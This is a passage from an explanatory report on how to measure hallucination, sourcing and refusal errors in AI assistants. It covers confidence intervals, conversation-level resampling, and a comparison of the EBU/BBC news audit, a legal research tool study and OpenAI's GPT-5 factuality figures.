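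This order suits problems in which the user can supply the missing information. It makes no sense for the museum example, because an assistant would get full marks for asking the visitor for the Monday opening time, which the visitor is trying to find out. An evaluator of a document assistant might instead give the top score to a reply that identifies the missing information and suggests where to find it. Any such scores reflect a judgement about what users need, so the evaluator should choose them before seeing the results and publish the number of replies at each level.

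### How much could be chance

A score from a sample of replies would change if the evaluator drew another sample. For an error rate $r$ among $n$ independent replies, the usual 95% margin is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

If raters find that 8 of 100 replies are hallucinations, the margin of error is 5.3 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 13%. The formula is rough for small counts. The Wilson interval works better for them and gives a range of 4% to 15% here. Quadrupling the sample only halves the margin, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 2,800 replies.

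Rates for a single question type have wider margins of error because they are based on fewer replies. B's missed refusal rate of 17% comes from 30 questions and has a margin of about 13 points. Yang and colleagues made *CRAG* large enough to keep the margin below 5 points for most of its categories.

These calculations assume that each reply is a separate piece of evidence, but turns from one conversation share a subject, a set of documents and often an earlier mistake. If every conversation has $m$ turns, and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in the same conversation, the sample is worth only this many independent replies:

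$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The human evaluation of *MTRAG* covered 159 tasks from 20 conversations, or about eight per conversation. If replies in the same conversation had a correlation of 0.2, the 159 would give about as much precision as 67 independent replies. For 100 replies from conversations of that length, the margin of error around a rate of 8% would grow from 5 percentage points to about 8. Rating more conversations therefore improves precision more than rating more turns of the same ones.

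An evaluator can calculate a fair interval without knowing the correlation by resampling whole conversations. A computer draws conversations at random from the test, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the test contains, and then recalculates the score. It does this several thousand times, and the range covering the middle 95% of the scores is the interval.

Asking the same question several times creates the same dependence. Do Rosario and colleagues report that OpenAI's product gave an answer in 22.2% of attempts at questions whose answers were not in the documents, with an interval of 13% to 35%. That interval treats the 54 attempts as independent, although they came from 18 questions asked three times each. If the product always responded the same way to the same question, there would be only 18 independent attempts, and the interval would be roughly 9% to 45%.

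A difference between two scores needs its own margin of error. Under the penalty rule, B leads A by 0.10. If the two had answered separate sets of 100 questions, the margin on that lead would be 0.22. Because they answered the same questions, the evaluator can subtract one score from the other for each question, which removes some of the chance variation. Even if A and B agreed as often as their totals allow, the margin would still be 0.12, so the lead could be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 0.10 would take at least 150 independent questions, and more if the questions came from the same conversations.

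## Rating live products whose sources are partly hidden

An outside auditor usually sees an assistant's reply and its links, but not everything the search returned. If the museum assistant answers "9:30" and links to a page that gives 10:00, the auditor can see that the link doesn't support the answer. But the assistant may have found "9:30" on a page it didn't cite, so the auditor can't be sure that the assistant made the time up.

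Three large measurements show how to work under these limits. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, reports how journalists rated news answers from four popular assistants. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024; published in a law journal in 2025) tests research tools sold to lawyers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives error rates for replies to typical ChatGPT prompts with web browsing on.

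| | EBU and BBC | Magesh and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity | Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, Ask Practical Law AI | Two GPT-5 models, o3 and GPT-4o |
| Date | Replies from May and June 2025 | Replies from March to May 2024 | Published August 2025 |
| Raters | 271 journalists | Researchers with legal expertise | A language model, partly checked by people |
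| Headline result | 45% of replies had a significant issue | 17–33% of replies contained a hallucination | 4.5% of claims were wrong, for the best model |

### Choosing the questions

The EBU and BBC started from questions that audiences had typed into search engines. They kept the 30 covered by the most participating broadcasters, without considering difficulty. Excluding sourcing issues, 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of replies about whether Trump was starting a trade war. A different set of 30 questions could therefore have produced a very different headline figure.

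Magesh and colleagues wanted hard questions, because vendors had claimed to avoid or even eliminate hallucinations. They wrote or collected 202:

| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Can a private litigant in the Eighth Circuit sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act? |
| False premise | 22 | Which case holds that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels? |
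| Factual recall | 30 | In what year did a court decide a given case? |

They publicly registered their list of questions before running the test, so nobody could accuse them of picking ones the products had failed. They acknowledge that their rates don't estimate how often lawyers get a bad answer in ordinary use.

Chatbots can do much better on a test made only of false premises. In August 2026, the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods. An assistant can reject a famous falsehood and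 still get the details of a news story wrong, so this result is consistent with the EBU and BBC findings.

Only a developer can sample real traffic, as OpenAI did to make its prompts representative. An outsider can approximate such a sample with search logs or questions collected from users. It is best to publish separate rates for these questions and for deliberately hard ones.

The broadcasters began each question with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", to see how assistants treated their journalism. Gemini often wrote "according to" the broadcaster without linking to it. The EBU and BBC suspect the request itself may have caused this, in which case ordinary users would see these unlinked attributions less often.

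Both the journalists and the legal researchers opened a new chat for every question, so their results don't cover errors that arise in follow-ups. An auditor who wants to measure those errors should write the follow-ups in advance, such as "And on Mondays?", and decide what to ask if the first reply makes the planned follow-up meaningless.

### Fixing the product and the date

A dispute over the legal study shows why an audit must identify the exact product it tested. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, refused the researchers' three requests for access to Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, so the researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product on the Westlaw platform. Ask Practical Law AI searches only practical guides written by the company's lawyers, while AI-Assisted Research also searches cases and statutes.

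LawNext (2024), a legal technology news site, called the comparison "apples to oranges" and argued that the difference undercut a premise of the study. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that academics alone should not have to supply evidence about products that companies sell. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the researchers added AI-Assisted Research in May 2024. It gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated nearly twice as often. The critics were right that the two products differ, but the results for the appropriate one did not support Thomson Reuters's marketing.

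The EBU and BBC tested the free versions of the assistants with default settings because most people probably use those. Broadcasters that normally block assistants from their websites lifted the blocks during the test, so the assistants had access to more journalism than usual. All the replies date from 24 May to 10 June 2025. A short test period reduces the risk that a product changes partway through. Magesh and colleagues noticed such a change in Lexis+ AI during their study.

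Even within a short period, one reply per question may be unrepresentative. Staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, describes mostly reliable answers, but also outdated information presented as current and a few clear inconsistencies. An auditor with less time could ask each question on three different days, as long as the analysis treats the repeats as one question.

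The record for each reply should include the product's full name, the subscription, any model name shown on screen, the settings, the country, the language and the date. The auditor should also turn off any memory of earlier chats, since it could change the answers.

### Saving what the user saw

The broadcasters saved the text of each reply, the address of every source and the position of each link. Position matters because a link after one sentence may not be meant to support the next. An auditor should also save a copy of each cited page the same day.

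Some products display more than their citations. The three legal tools listed the documents they had retrieved, though not which parts the model had received. In one Westlaw reply, a sentence about an exception to a legal rule had no citation. Its wording appeared in a Missouri case listed below the reply, and a higher court had overruled that case on that point. The researchers noticed several uncited statements based on overruled cases, which an auditor who checked only the citations would have missed. They suspect that the software removes citations to cases marked as bad law but leaves the statements in place.

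A long list of sources does not show which ones the model used. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT when asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, but its answer referred to only three. The others included articles on first-class train seats and an outbreak of mumps.

### What the raters decide

The journalists did not know which assistant had written each reply, and they judged it against the facts as they stood on the date of the reply. They rated accuracy, direct quotations, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, comments wrongly attributed to their own organisation, and context. For each criterion, they chose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

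Project teams then checked the evidence for every significant issue, which removes false alarms but does not find missed errors. The journalists' employers also had an interest in the outcome. They want assistants to credit and link to their work, and the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada is suing OpenAI over copyright. This does not justify dismissing the ratings, especially as the report documents many errors in detail, but borderline judgements would be more convincing from raters without such an interest.

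Expertise mattered more in the legal study, because many errors were visible only to someone who could read a judgment. Westlaw, for example, claimed that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which it has no power to do. The raters first judged whether a reply was correct. If it was, they then judged its sources:

| Content | Sources | Final label |
|---|---|---|
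| Incorrect: contains any false statement | Not judged | Hallucination |
| Correct | Misgrounded: a cited source does not support the claim | Hallucination |
| Correct | Ungrounded: an important claim has no citation | Incomplete |
| Correct | Grounded: valid sources support the important claims | Accurate |
| Refusal or irrelevant reply | Not judged | Incomplete |

Suppose a user asks whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. "Yes" with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established this, is accurate. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded, and "yes" with no citation is ungrounded. "Grounded" is stricter here than "supported" elsewhere because the source must also be valid law that applies to the question, so an answer that faithfully reports an overruled case is not grounded.

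A fourth rater, working only from the written instructions, relabelled 48 replies and chose the same final label for 85.4% of them (a kappa of 0.77). That is reassuring for such difficult material, although the small sample gives the agreement rate a margin of error of about 10 points.

OpenAI automated most of the work. A model with web access extracted the factual claims from each reply and checked them for major and minor errors. People then independently judged claims the grader had extracted, and agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. That is plausible, since people miss many errors in confident text, but the inspectors worked for the developer. The check also could not reveal errors in claims the grader had failed to extract.

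The 75% is also hard to interpret because the grader marked at most 12.9% of any model's claims as wrong. If people had checked a random sample of those claims, they would have rejected claims that the grader accepted in at least 12% of cases. That would be surprising if the grader finds more errors than people do. The sample may have contained extra errors, or people may have been allowed to answer "unsure". Either possibility would make the 75% unsuitable for correcting the published rates.

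### How each study treats refusals

The assistants in the news study refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. The EBU and BBC left these refusals out of the error rates, which hardly affects the results because there were so few. The broadcasters had deliberately chosen questions on topics they had covered, so an assistant should rarely have needed to refuse. The low number is therefore weak evidence for the report's view that assistants answer whether or not they can do so well. To measure abstention, the broadcasters would have needed questions that no available source answers.

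Without the retrieved passages, an auditor can't tell whether the model overlooked the answer or the search never found it, but can still check whether the answer was available to the product as a whole. For example, Perplexity claimed that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had no information on why people hate Tesla, but RTP's staff found that it had published articles on the subject. Perplexity also found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that "according to" the broadcaster he had not. Raters should label that conclusion as a denial.

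In the legal study, refusals count as incomplete answers and remain in the total. There is an exception for questions with a false premise, where "I cannot find any information on this topic" counts as correct but "I cannot provide you with any information" does not. The last column of the next table leaves out incomplete answers:

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
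|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 18% | Nearly half |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates, but Ask Practical Law AI kept its rate down by leaving most questions without a complete answer. When it did give a complete answer, it was wrong or badly sourced about half the time.

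OpenAI does not state in its card how it counted refusals in the test on ChatGPT prompts. A reply that only declines contains no factual claim, so it presumably does not affect the share of claims that are wrong. OpenAI measured abstention separately with *AbstentionBench*, where its GPT-5 reasoning model recognised 53% of the cases that called for abstention and o3 recognised 44%.

### Telling the failures apart

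An auditor should check the cited page and then the fact, following the tracing procedure described earlier as far as the product allows. Here is what the two checks can establish about replies to the question of when the museum opens on Sundays:

| Reply and finding | Label | What the hidden passages might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "10:00"; the cited page gives 10:00, but the museum now opens at 11:00 | Outdated source | The model may not have used the page |
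| "9:30"; the cited page gives 9:30 for Saturdays | Misread | Another page may give 9:30 for Sundays |
| "9:30"; the cited page gives no times, and no other source turns up | No source found, probably invented | An uncited page may give 9:30 |
| "11:00"; the cited page is about concerts | True but badly sourced | The model may have read the right page and linked the wrong one |
| "11:00"; the link is dead | True, source not verifiable | The page may have existed, or the model may have invented the address |

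None of the three studies records all these differences in its ratings:

| Failure | EBU and BBC | Magesh and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Only in written comments | Only invented sources, in otherwise correct replies | No |
| Misread | Partly, for the broadcaster's own content | Yes, as a likely cause | No |
| Outdated | Only in written comments | Partly, together with other inapplicable sources | No |
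| Badly sourced | Yes, but together with missing links | Yes, but only in otherwise correct replies | No |

The journalists' comments contain clear cases of each failure. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave two quotations that nobody could find. Gemini misread a White House page about tariffs imposed to punish inaction on fentanyl trafficking, and described them as tariffs on fentanyl-related goods. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. ChatGPT cited a Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle for its claim that Francis was still Pope. The first three all count as inaccuracies in the ratings, so the published percentages can't show which of these three kinds was most common.

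When journalists found a significant inaccuracy, they recorded on the form whether it involved misreporting their own organisation's content. They answered yes for 288 of 464 replies (62%). This suggests that many serious errors arose after the assistant had a relevant source, although some of these replies named the broadcaster without linking to any article.

Magesh and colleagues did not judge the sources of incorrect replies, so their labels don't distinguish an invented statement from a faithful report of a bad source. They partly made up for this by comparing each hallucinated reply with the list of retrieved documents and recording likely causes. These causes are informed guesses, because the researchers could not see the exact text each model had received. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations in Lexis+ AI and 20% of those in Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. Reasoning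 errors, which include misreading, contributed to 28% and 61% respectively. An engineer would therefore start with the search in Lexis+ AI and with the language model in Westlaw's product.

OpenAI's published rates show only whether claims are true, so they separate none of these failures.

### Why the published rates differ

Much of the gap between the headline rates of 45%, 17–33% and 4.5% comes from what each study counted rather than from differences between the products.

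The threshold for an error has a large effect. These four rates all come from the same 2,709 news replies:

| What counts as an error | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| A significant inaccuracy, leaving quotations aside | 17% |
| Any inaccuracy, leaving quotations aside | 48% |
| A significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| Any issue of any kind | 81% |

The threshold can also change the ranking. Gemini had the worst headline rate, with significant issues in 76% of its replies, compared with 30–37% for the others. Most of these issues were sourcing problems, and 42% of its replies had no direct link. But it had the lowest rate of significant inaccuracies outside quotations, at 14%, compared with 16% for Perplexity, 18% for Copilot and 20% for ChatGPT. Its lead over Perplexity could be due to chance. Without Gemini, the study's headline figure would have been about 34%.

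The legal study was stricter about facts, because any false statement made a reply incorrect, even if the statement didn't matter to the answer. This penalises long replies. Westlaw's replies averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so Westlaw had more opportunities to make a mistake.

The unit matters as well. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the system card, gives rates for claims and for replies:

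| Model | Claims with any error | Replies with a major error | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

For the GPT-5 reasoning model, these figures imply about one wrong claim for every three replies. If no reply contained more than one wrong claim, about 34% of replies contained an error. Under the legal study's strict standard, the headline rate for the same replies could have been 34% instead of 4.5%.

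When studies use a similar error threshold and unit, their results can be similar. GPT-4o was the default model in free ChatGPT when the broadcasters ran their test. Journalists found a significant inaccuracy in 20% of ChatGPT's replies, and OpenAI's grader found a major error in 21% of GPT-4o's. The questions and raters were different, so the similarity may be partly due to chance. But it suggests that the broadcasters' 45% and OpenAI's much lower figures conflict less than they appear to.

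The choice of questions explains some of the remaining differences. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, the GPT-5 reasoning model made errors in 0.7–1.0% of claims on three public sets of factual prompts, also with browsing on. That is less than a quarter of its rate on ChatGPT prompts, though OpenAI also used a different grading method.

Finally, products change quickly, so an old rate does not describe the current version. The EBU and BBC published their results on 21 October 2025, but by 16 October free ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to a GPT-5 model. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the legal researchers tested it in spring 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to cover older products. Old figures are still quoted, however. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance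 frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated the 45% figure in July 2026, more than a year after the assistants had written the replies being rated.

Measuring a trend in live products is difficult because everything else has to stay the same. In the BBC's tests, the share of replies with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in 2025. But the BBC used paid or business versions of three of the four assistants in the earlier test and free versions of all four in the later one. The later test also included fewer questions about fast-moving stories, because the broadcasters had to agree on the questions further in advance. The assistants may well have improved, but easier questions could account for part of the fall. An auditor who plans to repeat a test should keep a fixed set of questions whose answers rarely change, add a new set of current ones each time,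 and report the two separately.
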